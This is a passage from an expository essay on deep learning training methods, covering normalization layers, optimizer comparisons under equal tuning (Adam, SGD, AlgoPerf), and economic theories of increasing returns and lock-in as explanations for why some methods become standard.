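As in Adam, ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale and shift as two extra weights, which let it undo the normalization where that lowers the loss. If a unit's sums for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean and variance are both 5, and the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

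Ioffe and Szegedy offered users "much higher learning rates" and less care over the starting weights. They tested this on ImageNet with a version of Inception, an image network:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
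| The same at a higher rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Without normalization, a learning rate of 0.0075 made Inception's weights grow until they overflowed. The well-known 14-fold speed-up, from 31.0 to 2.1 million training steps, also depended on other changes, such as removing dropout and cutting the L2 penalty to a fifth. Normalization alone cut the steps by a little over half. It also made it possible to train Inception with sigmoid units, an older type that is hard to train in deep networks. Accuracy with these units rose from no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes to 69.8 percent.

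As with AdamW, the gain in convenience and the gain in performance came together, so the method's success does not separate them.

### Why a poor learning rate does less harm

If we double the weights in the example above, the four sums become 4, 8, 12 and 16. Their mean and standard deviation double too, so the normalized values stay the same. If we ignore ε, multiplying a unit's weights by any positive number c has no effect on its output. This property is called scale invariance.

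The gradient does change. At the larger weights, a change has to be c times as big to have the same effect on the loss, so the gradient is c times smaller. Only the direction of the weight vector matters to the output, and a step that is c times shorter, on a vector that is c times longer, turns it by only 1/c² as much. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, therefore defined, for gradient descent:

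effective learning rate = learning rate / ‖w‖²

If a weight vector and its gradient both have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step has length 0.1 and turns the vector by about 0.1 radians. Doubling the vector (c = 2) halves the gradient to length 0.5, so the step has length 0.05 and turns the vector, now of length 2, by about 0.025 radians. The effective learning rate has fallen to a quarter of its original value, and the user would need a learning rate of 0.4 to get the original turn back.

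This makes training correct itself when the rate is too high. Since stretching the weight vector leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along it, and each gradient descent step is at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, every step makes the vector longer:

new ‖w‖² = ‖w‖² + learning rate² × ‖gradient‖²

For a vector and a gradient that both start at length 1, a single step has these effects:

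| Learning rate | Length after one step | Effective learning rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00005 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 100.005 | 0.010 |

A user who sets the learning rate to 100 wastes the first step, which changes the direction of the weights almost completely, but training then continues much as it would at a rate of 0.01. In the single-weight example without normalization, a rate of 0.21 was enough to make training diverge.

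*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) turned this argument into a proof. With any fixed learning rate for the scale-invariant weights, gradient descent approaches a point where the gradient is zero, asymptotically as fast as the best known guarantee for a tuned rate. The proof assumes a well-chosen rate for the remaining weights and a smooth loss, which rules out the most common type of unit.

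They also trained an image network at learning rates from 0.01 to 100. With batch normalization, the training loss went to zero at every rate. When they reset the weight vectors to their old length after each step, training got stuck at the high rates, which is good evidence that the growth of the weights is what lets training succeed at those rates. With batch normalization, accuracy on new images stayed above 75 percent at all rates, but getting the best accuracy still required tuning the rate. Without normalization, the network did no better than chance at rates of 1 and above.

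Normalization also changes what weight decay does. Shrinking the weights of a normalized layer can't make the network's function simpler, because the function doesn't depend on their length. Van Laarhoven showed that it raises the effective learning rate instead. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective rate in one network's first layer fell tenfold over 50 epochs (passes through the data) without weight decay, and stayed roughly constant between scheduled cuts with it. Changing the weight decay therefore also changes the effective learning rate. In van Laarhoven's experiments with gradient descent, doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate setting meant halving the other. Adam only partly removes this dependence. It cancels the change in the gradient's size but not the change in the weights' length, so doubling the weights halves the effective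 rate. Van Laarhoven suggested fixing the length of the weights, which would remove a hyperparameter. Hyperball, the optimizer wrapper in Wen, Dang and colleagues' *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), uses a similar idea.

### The dispute over covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization speeds up training mainly by holding the mean and variance of layer inputs steady. In their explanation, each update to the early layers changes the inputs of the later ones, which have to keep adapting. They called this internal covariate shift. They also noticed the smaller gradients.

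Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by adding the shift back. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 without normalization, with normalization, and with random noise added after each normalization layer. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, so the layer inputs were less stable than in the unnormalized network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training. They also measured the shift as the change in a layer's gradient after the earlier layers update, and found about as much of it with normalization as without, and sometimes more.

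They proposed that normalization helps by making the loss smoother. The gradient then changes more slowly along a step, so it remains accurate over a longer distance. Lower curvature also allows a higher learning rate, as in the single-weight example. Other normalization methods had a similar effect, although they shifted the distributions more than training without normalization did. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposed another explanation, that normalization separates the length of a weight vector from its direction and lets training adjust them independently. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, normalization makes optimization easier.

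By 2018 most deep learning models used batch normalization by default, and researchers saw no reason to remove it when the original explanation for why it worked failed. They had likewise kept using Adam after its convergence proof turned out to be wrong.

### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Batch normalization is inconvenient because, during training, the output for one example depends on the others in its batch. After training, the network may have to process one example at a time, so it also needs stored averages in place of the batch's mean and variance. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, instead took the mean and variance over all the units of a layer for a single example, so the batch doesn't matter and the computation is the same in training and in use. The method also suits recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and have to handle sentences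 of different lengths.

Layer normalization was easier to use than batch normalization, but not always more accurate. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 8.25 percent of images with batch normalization, 8.96 percent with no normalization and 10.49 percent with layer normalization. Layer normalization became standard in language models, where batch statistics were awkward to use, but convolutional image networks had less to gain from it and could lose accuracy.

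Zhang and Sennrich's own proposal, RMSNorm, leaves out the mean:

output = scale × x / √(mean of x² + ε)

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" (2019) suggested that layer normalization works because it controls the size of the signals, and that centring them on zero adds little. On English–German translation, a network with RMSNorm, which skips the centring, scored 26.8 BLEU against 26.6 for layer normalization. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better.) Each thousand training steps took 231 seconds instead of 248. RMSNorm cut training time by a third or more in some recurrent networks.

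RMSNorm was convenient because users could swap it in for layer normalization, keep every other setting and expect the same quality in less time, although it made nothing easier to tune. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, showed that the preceding layers can often do the centring instead. Many networks trained with layer normalization can therefore switch to RMSNorm and run 2 to 12 percent faster without any change in their predictions.

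### Normalization before each block

In language models, the position of the layer turned out to matter as much as its formula. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, which alternate attention blocks, where each token draws information from other tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output. The original design of 2017, now called Post-LN, normalizes after this addition, while Pre-LN normalizes only what enters the block:

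Post-LN: new x = normalize(x + block(x))

Pre-LN: new x = x + block(normalize(x))

Post-LN Transformers need warm-up, in which the learning rate starts tiny and rises over the first few thousand steps. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, measured its effect on German–English translation. A Post-LN model scored about 34 BLEU with 4,000 warm-up steps and 8.45 with none. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at a peak learning rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 at 0.001. Warm-up length was another hyperparameter to tune, and a wrong value could ruin a run.

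Their analysis of simplified networks at the start of training traced the problem to large gradients near the output. In Pre-LN, the sum running along the shortcuts grows with depth, and a final normalization layer divides by its size, which keeps those gradients small. Without warm-up, Pre-LN models reached about 34 BLEU in 9 epochs instead of 15. Wortsman and colleagues, however, still used 5,000 steps of warm-up in their Pre-LN models, and found that longer warm-up made the models less sensitive to the learning rate, especially the larger ones.

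Whether this convenience came with lower peak performance after tuning is disputed. *GradInit* (2021) reports that Post-LN tends to outperform Pre-LN when it trains successfully, while *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) cites work in which Pre-LN does better. The argument that Pre-LN lowers peak performance has grown stronger as models have become deeper. Chen and Wei (2026) argue in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* that the later layers of a deep Pre-LN model contribute too little because the signal on the shortcut is so much larger than their output.

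According to Chen and Wei of ByteDance, Post-LN fails because each block divides the gradient passing back along the shortcut by about √2, which reduces it by a factor of about 4 billion over 64 blocks. Their design, KEEL, multiplies the shortcut by the number of blocks before normalizing and adds a second normalization inside each block. By their formula, the multiplication preserves 99 percent of the gradient over 64 blocks. KEEL trained stably with more than 1,000 layers, tolerated higher learning rates than Pre-LN and beat it by 16.5 percent on mathematics and code. If the result holds up elsewhere, the field spent years with the design that was easier to train and gave up some performance in deep models. But plain Post-LN was not a real option at that depth. *SpanNorm* (2026) reports that it failed to converge in tests where several newer arrangements beat Pre-LN on a model with 5 billion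 weights. KEEL became a serious rival to Pre-LN only once it was also easy to train.

### Normalizing queries and keys

Large Transformers could still diverge because of attention. Each token produces a query and a key, and the product of one token's query with another's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. The network converts these scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. Scores of 1 and 2 give shares of 27 and 73 percent, but scores of 10 and 20 give the second token more than 99.99 percent. If the queries and keys grow during training, each token ends up attending to a single other token, and training can fail.

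Query-key normalization rescales the query and key vectors before multiplying them. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced it to improve translation. Combined with earlier techniques, it beat the previous best combination by an average of 0.928 BLEU over five language pairs. It later became popular because it stabilizes training. Wortsman and colleagues recount that attention scores grew during the training of a vision model with 22 billion weights, and that its developers added the normalization to stop the growth.

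"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reproduced a training failure seen in large models by raising the learning rate in small ones. With query-key normalization, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained to a low loss even at a rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate tested. μP, which keeps the best learning rate the same across model sizes, did not remove the need for query-key normalization at high rates. Among normalization layers, query-key normalization is the clearest case of a method spreading because it prevents failed runs.

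### Networks without normalization

If the main benefit of normalization is that it makes training easier to get right, careful design might achieve the same without it. Simply removing the layers does not work. Zhang and Sennrich's Transformer without normalization failed to train and scored zero. Fixup, published in 2019 by Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma, sets the starting weights so that networks with shortcuts train stably without normalization. *GradInit* lists German–English translation scores of 34.5 BLEU for a Fixup Transformer and 35.6 for a standard one, although the two used different optimizers and Fixup still needed warm-up. Zhang and Sennrich objected that users could not switch to Fixup freely, since they would have to change the initialization throughout the network.

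The normalizer-free networks of Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) did better, reaching 86.5 percent on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. Smaller versions matched a leading batch-normalized network while training up to 8.7 times faster. Brock and colleagues kept training stable by shrinking any gradient that was too large relative to the weights it would change. This limits the relative size of a step, much as scale invariance does, but someone has to choose the limit, and larger batches needed a stricter one. Normalizer-free networks still did not displace normalization, which is evidence against the idea that the method with the best tuned performance always becomes standard.

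Dynamic Tanh, from Jiachen Zhu and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a drop-in replacement. It passes each signal through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1:

output = scale × tanh(αx) + shift

In Dynamic Tanh, the network learns α, and the layer computes no means or variances. A standard vision Transformer scored 82.5 percent on ImageNet with it and 82.3 percent with layer normalization. Dynamic Tanh adds one setting, the starting value of α. A default of 0.5 worked well for most tasks, but language models did better with tuned values, which were lower for wider models. Dynamic Tanh also lacks layer normalization's scale invariance, so doubling x changes the output. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proposes a similar function as a faster and more stable alternative, but still describes Pre-LN as the default in most large language models.

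### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Transformers now apply normalization in more places. Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both before and after each block, an arrangement called Peri-LN. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Pre-LN lets activations grow very large in deep models, and the second normalization limits that growth. Query-key normalization is also widespread. Wen and colleagues include it in test models patterned on Alibaba's Qwen3, and *SwiftQK* (2026) reports that several recent families of open models apply it using RMSNorm.

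Some of these families chose a version that is harder to run across several chips. An attention block has several heads, which compare queries and keys independently. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes normalizing each head separately as common practice, and Wortsman and colleagues found that this performed better in their small models. The families in *SwiftQK* instead normalize across all heads at once. When developers split a layer among several chips, each chip holds only part of the vector being normalized, so the chips have to exchange data before any of them can finish.

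## 2017 to 2025: comparisons with equal tuning

Papers that introduce a training method nearly always report that it beats the older ones. The inventors have a stronger reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so the lead may come from the method or from the extra tuning. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues looked at how the original papers on popular optimizers had tuned them. They found four learning rates tested for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, five for Adam and twelve for AdamW, largely on different datasets, so nobody could rank the three from those results.

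From 2017 onwards, several groups ran comparisons in which every method got a similar amount of tuning. The first big dispute was about Adam.

### SGD's lead on new data

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that Adam does worse than SGD on new data and needs just as much tuning. They argued the same about Adam's predecessors, AdaGrad and RMSProp, which are also adaptive methods.

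Their first argument used an invented problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The first input is the label itself, so a classifier that used only this input would never be wrong. The next two inputs are always 1. Each remaining input is a mark that appears in only one example. A positive example has one mark and a negative example has five. The marks don't help classify new examples, but a classifier can use them to memorize the training set.

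Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative examples, and all weights start at zero. The first gradient has size 100 for the label input, 20 for each constant input and 1 for each mark. Gradient descent moves the weights in these proportions at first and ends with a weight of 0.97 on the label and 0.01 on each constant. A new positive example then scores 0.99 and a new negative one −0.94, so gradient descent classifies both correctly. Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so all the weights move equally far and end at 0.25 or −0.25. With these weights, Adam classifies the training examples correctly with the help of their marks. But the marks of a new example did not appear in training and contribute nothing, so a new positive example scores 0.75 and a new negative one 0.25, and Adam classifies both as positive.

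Wilson and colleagues chose this problem to show an extreme case. They then trained real networks on four tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and parsing English sentences with two kinds of model. They tried at least five learning rates for each optimizer and added more if the best one was at the edge of the range. They also tuned how the learning rate fell during training and left the other settings at their defaults.

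SGD misclassified 7.65 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, against 9.60 percent for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The other gaps were mostly small. On one of the parsing tasks, SGD's best score was 91.24 out of 100 and Adam's was 91.11. Adam reached its best score after 6 passes through the data, while SGD took 18 passes to match it and 31 to reach its own best. In the same year, Loshchilov and Hutter offered a narrower explanation for Adam's poor results on images, arguing that the usual implementation of weight decay hardly works in Adam.

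The claim about tuning is harder to accept. Wilson and colleagues did show that tuning improved on Adam's defaults in every task. But the best learning rates, which they list in an appendix, varied much less for Adam than for SGD with momentum:

| Optimizer | CIFAR-10 | *War and Peace* | Parsing, first model | Parsing, second model | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
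| SGD with momentum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 |
| AdaGrad | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 25 |
| RMSProp | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | not tested | 0.002 | 7 |
| Adam | 0.0003 | 0.000625 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 7 |

On all four tasks, Adam's best learning rate was within a factor of about three of its default, 0.001. The default for SGD in Torch, the library used for the CIFAR-10 experiment, was also 0.001, but SGD's best rate on that task was 500 times higher. Results from four tasks and a coarse grid aren't conclusive, but someone who could do only one run would have been much safer with Adam. Wilson and colleagues wrote that they were not sure why Adam remained so popular, and its safer default may be part of the reason.

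### SGD as a limiting case of Adam

Dami Choi and colleagues objected in 2019 that comparisons like this one don't tune Adam fully. Most people leave ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor, at its default of 10⁻⁸. Tuning ε like any other hyperparameter lets Adam imitate SGD with momentum.

To see this, start from Adam's step, α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), and let the learning rate grow along with ε by setting α = a × ε, where a is fixed:

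step = a × ε × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) = a × m̂ / (√v̂/ε + 1)

As ε grows, √v̂/ε goes to zero and the step approaches a × m̂, a fixed rate times an average of past gradients. This is SGD with momentum. Adam's bias correction still changes the early steps, but a learning-rate schedule can cancel that effect. If β₁ is also zero, m̂ is the current gradient and the result is plain SGD.

The change is gradual. The table shows Adam's first step for two weights, one with a gradient of 100 and one with a gradient of 1, as a multiple of the learning rate:

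| ε | Step for a gradient of 100 | Step for a gradient of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 |

In SGD the ratio would be 100. A search that covers large values of ε includes a method very close to SGD, so Adam's tuned peak can't be lower than SGD's. A large ε would also fix Adam's poor performance on the invented problem above. Choi and colleagues found that Adam never did worse than SGD with momentum in their experiments.

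The argument is correct, but it concerns the best performance each optimizer can reach after tuning, and tuning ε makes Adam harder to use. The right learning rate depends on ε, so a user who raises ε by a factor of 100 may have to raise the learning rate by nearly as much. Someone who suspects that Adam would work best when imitating SGD would save time by running SGD. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues similarly argued that knowing one optimizer contains another doesn't tell us how easy it is to find the settings that make the more general one better.

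### Nine tasks at every budget

Their own benchmark measured how easy it is to find good settings. It covers nine tasks, including image classification, film reviews, *War and Peace* and an artificial quadratic function. To decide where to search, they first tried settings drawn from wide ranges on these tasks, kept those that came within 20 percent of the best result, and fitted a probability distribution to each hyperparameter. They then ran random searches from these distributions and calculated the expected best result for each number of trials.

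They also calculated how likely each optimizer is to give the best result on a randomly chosen task. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to do so at every budget, with a probability of 58 percent in their summary chart, which covers up to about 60 trials. If the chart's percentages follow the order of its labels, the probability was 17 percent for Adam with all four settings tuned, 13 percent for SGD with a tuned learning rate, and 12 percent for SGD with a tuned learning-rate schedule. Momentum and weight decay were fixed in both versions of SGD.

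On average over the tasks, the two versions of SGD were about 20 percent behind Adam early in the search and 10 percent behind at the end. The curves had flattened by then, so more trials would probably not have closed the gap.

The results for each task show the disadvantage of tuning extra settings. Each score below is an average of the expected best result over the whole search, with more weight on early trials. "Rate only" means the search tuned the learning rate and kept the other settings fixed. SGD's three settings are the learning rate, momentum and weight decay.

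| Task | Adam, rate only | Adam, four settings | SGD, rate only | SGD, three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photographs (accuracy, %) | 91.6 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy, %) | 78.8 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy, %) | 42.0 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.2 |
| House numbers (accuracy, %) | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Film reviews (accuracy, %) | 85.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
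| *War and Peace* (accuracy, %) | 56.9 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 44.4 |
| Autoencoder, digits (loss) | 28.9 | 33.1 | 54.0 | 35.2 |
| Autoencoder, clothing (loss) | 24.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| Quadratic function (loss) | 89.9 | 95.4 | 87.4 | 87.5 |

Tuning all four settings made Adam worse on every task by this measure. One reason may be that the searches drew each setting independently, so a large ε rarely came with the large learning rate it needs. SGD still beat Adam on CIFAR-10, even though the measure favours methods that are easy to tune. This is consistent with what Wilson and colleagues found on that dataset.

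The summary charts understate how well SGD can perform because they include only the versions with momentum fixed at 0.9. On the digits autoencoder, letting momentum vary reduced SGD's loss from 54.0 to 35.2. Some of Adam's average lead therefore comes from a default that suited SGD badly on one task.

Prabhu Teja S and colleagues concluded that Adam's real value is "its amenability to hyperparameter search", replying to the "marginal value" in the title of Wilson and colleagues' paper. They accepted that SGD sometimes gives the best result but said its best settings are tedious to find.

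### Fifteen optimizers at their defaults

The dispute so far was about two old methods, but new ones kept appearing. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) listed more than a hundred optimizers and tested the fifteen they considered most popular. They used eight problems, four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets: one run at the default settings, or 25, 50 or 75 runs of random search. The experiment took 53,760 training runs.

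No optimizer performed best on every problem. Adam was often near the top, and newer methods did not consistently beat it. Tuning helped, but with diminishing returns. With a constant learning rate, 50 tuning runs improved on the default settings by a median of about 3.4 percent.

The optimizers differed much more at their defaults than after tuning. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percentage points above or below Adam, calculated from the comparisons in Schmidt and colleagues' slides:

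| Optimizer | Both at default settings | Both after 25 tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| AMSBound | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| SGD | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Lookahead with RAdam | −4.5 | +2.8 |
| Nesterov momentum | −17.3 | +1.5 |
| AMSGrad | −37.9 | +0.4 |
| SGD with momentum | −39.7 | +1.1 |
| Adadelta | −42.4 | −0.5 |

All fifteen optimizers were within 3.3 points of each other after tuning, compared with 44 points at their default settings. Adam was among the better optimizers at its defaults, but after tuning, every other optimizer except Adadelta beat it on this task. The only reason these results give for choosing Adam is that it did well without tuning, which matters to a researcher who can do only one run.

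The figure for AMSGrad is surprising because the method is almost identical to Adam. AMSGrad did slightly better than Adam after tuning, so the problem is probably its default values, not its update rule. Someone who switched from Adam and kept Adam's values might never have noticed a problem, but someone who used AMSGrad's own defaults would have got a very bad first impression.

These results also suggest spending a tuning budget on trying several optimizers at their defaults. This treats the choice of optimizer as another hyperparameter, one with good values already known. On CIFAR-10, AMSBound had the best default result, and only two of the fifteen optimizers beat it after 25 tuning runs each. A researcher could have found AMSBound in 15 runs, one per optimizer. On most of their problems, Schmidt and colleagues found that trying several optimizers at their defaults worked about as well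 as tuning one.

They warned that this might not hold for Transformers, which their benchmark left out. Their longest training run took five and a half hours on an old graphics chip.

### Older methods that caught up after tuning

Researchers in other fields were finding that tuning could erase a new method's lead. In work presented in 2018, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retested language models and found that standard LSTMs, a type of recurrent network from the 1990s, beat more recent designs after a large automatic search for good settings.

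In the same year, Mario Lucic and colleagues compared generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants with different losses, but most reached similar scores with enough tuning and enough training runs from new random weights.

Peter Henderson and colleagues found a related problem in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. Results varied so much with the settings and the random starting point that a reported improvement could be hard to interpret. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues cite all three cases as evidence that tuning can explain reported advances.

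If rival methods perform almost equally well when tuned, their peak performance can't explain why one of them becomes standard. Convenience could explain it, but so could an early start or a famous laboratory, and comparisons of tuned models don't distinguish between these explanations.

### The AlgoPerf competition

The largest attempt at a fair comparison is AlgoPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the paper that introduced it, attributed a lack of progress in training algorithms to the absence of a convincing way to compare them. AlgoPerf fixes the hardware, the networks and the target level of performance for each task so that timings are comparable. The first competition had eight main tasks, including speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans, and several of them used Transformers.

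Entrants could choose between two tracks, which MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes as simulations of two kinds of user. External tuning is for a user with several machines. The algorithm comes with a range for each hyperparameter, the organizers try a fixed number of settings in parallel, and timing stops when one of them reaches the target. Self-tuning is for a user with one machine, so the algorithm has to make any adjustments during a single run. The external tuning score doesn't count time spent on parallel runs that fail, so an optimizer that succeeds with one setting in five can score as well as one that succeeds with all five, if its best run is as fast.

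Ten teams entered 18 algorithms. Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, won the external-tuning track by training 28 percent faster than the baseline. Shampoo multiplies a layer's gradient by matrices that reflect how the gradients of different weights vary together, whereas Adam rescales each weight separately. Schedule-Free AdamW, which removes the need to plan how the learning rate falls, won the self-tuning track with a lead of 8 percent. According to MLCommons, four entries beat the baseline in the external-tuning track, but only the winner did in the self-tuning track.

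In the competition, an optimizer more elaborate than Adam was clearly faster when both had a modest amount of tuning, so Adam's dominance does not prove that it performs best. But eliminating the need for user tuning was much harder than improving on a tuned algorithm. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the competition, calls fully automatic training "a serious challenge". It also reports that five entries were each fastest on at least one of the eight tasks, similar to the shifting rankings in Schmidt and colleagues' benchmark.

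Kasimbeg and colleagues have since added language modelling as a ninth task. Their comparison of Muon, NAdamW and two other optimizers, in which the winner depended on the tuning budget, used this extended version. The time limits for one run range from 46 minutes for medical scans to 18 hours for a vision Transformer and total 74 hours for the nine tasks, so a search over 100 settings could take up to 7,400 hours on the benchmark's machines. The ninth task matters because a lead on small networks may not last on larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2026) reports that on language models the advantage of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW shrinks from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as the models grow.

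### Search ranges and the weight of early trials

Equal tuning budgets do not make a comparison fair if one method has a better search range. Choi and colleagues, whom Schmidt and colleagues quote, wrote that the search space "may be the single most important factor explaining the rankings". The best learning rates from 2017, for example, were between 0.0003 and 0.002 for Adam and between 0.1 and 1 for plain SGD. A shared range that covers both must span a factor of more than 3,000, and each optimizer would then waste most of its trials on values that suit the other.

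When each optimizer has its own range, someone has to choose it. Wilson and colleagues and Choi and colleagues chose ranges by hand for each task. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues criticized this as a source of human bias and set their own ranges with an automatic procedure, but the procedure used largely the same tasks as the final test, and they did not count the computation it required. The choice of ranges also affected their results. SGD did better at low budgets when they chose its learning rate and momentum together, through the combination learning rate / (1 − momentum), but it still trailed Adam at every budget.

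Schmidt and colleagues reply that users face the same problem. If an optimizer needs tuning and its inventors don't say where to search, that is a defect of the optimizer, and a benchmark should count it. AlgoPerf does this by making entrants supply the search ranges. But an entrant can spend months narrowing the ranges beforehand without using any of the tuning budget. The rule is fair to users, who don't have to find the ranges themselves, but it favours teams with a lot of computing power.

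A deeper objection is that a benchmark with small budgets counts convenience as performance. The averages in the table of nine tasks use weights that fall steadily from the first trial to the last. In a search of 100 trials, the first 50 get about three-quarters of the weight and the last gets none. By that standard, Adam is the better optimizer largely because it is easier to tune, so its merit can't be separated from its convenience.

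Prabhu Teja S and colleagues would answer that nobody has an unlimited budget, so only the performance users can reach matters to them. This is good advice for choosing an optimizer, but explaining why one became standard requires comparing results at the defaults with results after a long search. On CIFAR-10, Adam did better than SGD with momentum at the defaults but worse after tuning. Loshchilov and Hutter noted in 2017 that SGD with momentum still gave the best results on popular image datasets. Researchers working on those datasets competed over fractions of a percent, so they had good reason to run a long search. If convenience alone had decided which optimizer became standard, Adam should have taken over image classification first.

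## Explanations from history and sociology

Economists and sociologists studied competition between typewriter keyboards, railway gauges and laboratory techniques long before machine learning researchers asked why some methods become standard. These earlier theories add possible causes besides convenience and tuned performance, such as the number of earlier users and the equipment people already have.

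### Increasing returns and lock-in

A method often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because users fix bugs, write tutorials and find good settings. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that it can make the choice of a standard depend on chance.

In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between methods A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose the method a person prefers is worth 10 points to them and the other is worth 5, and each earlier user of a method adds 2:

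payoff from the preferred method = 10 + 2 × its earlier users

payoff from the other method = 5 + 2 × its earlier users

At first everyone follows their own taste. But once A has three more users than B, those extra users are worth 6 points, which outweighs a 5-point preference for B. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing, which is called lock-in.

Before lock-in, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. Its chance of winning is therefore the average of its chances at the two neighbouring leads, which means that the chance rises in equal steps:

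| A's lead over B | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A becomes standard | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |

The first person to arrive shifts A's chance of winning from one half to two thirds or one third, and lock-in takes nine arrivals on average. If each earlier user matters less, random differences in who arrives have more time to even out. In the economic historian Douglas Puffert's version in *Path Dependence*, a preference is worth 2 points and each earlier user adds 0.1. Lock-in then requires a lead of more than 20 users, which takes about 440 arrivals on average.

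An earlier version of the model, in Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), also covers methods that become less attractive as they spread. Two such methods end up with about half the users each, whatever order the users arrive in. With increasing returns, where methods become more attractive as they spread, one method ends up with all the users. Nobody can predict which one, and once it has won, a small subsidy to the other doesn't help.

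Arthur also described a case in which the worse method wins. Method A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains 1 point with every ten users. Method B starts at 4 points and gains 3 with every ten users. Everyone who looks only at current payoffs chooses A. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 if those users had chosen it instead.

Optimizers can have increasing returns too, because popularity makes a method easier to tune. If the standard method is also the easiest to use, we can't tell from that alone whether its ease of use or its popularity came first.

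### The dispute over inferior standards

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, argued that markets rarely get stuck with a bad standard that they could have avoided. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that an early choice can persist without doing harm, or can prove worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known about. They count an early choice that persists as a market failure only if people could have known of a better option that was worth the cost of switching. In that case, the owner of the better option has a chance to profit by selling it below cost to the first users and raising the price once it has overtaken the established one.

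*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard was inferior. QWERTY is the usual example of a bad standard, and supposedly beat the faster Dvorak layout because typists had already learned it. In laboratory experiments described by the history blog Jane Takes On History (*Battle of the Keys*, 2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. The VHS video format was not clearly worse than Betamax either. By the time Betamax tapes could record for two hours, VHS tapes could record for four, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977.

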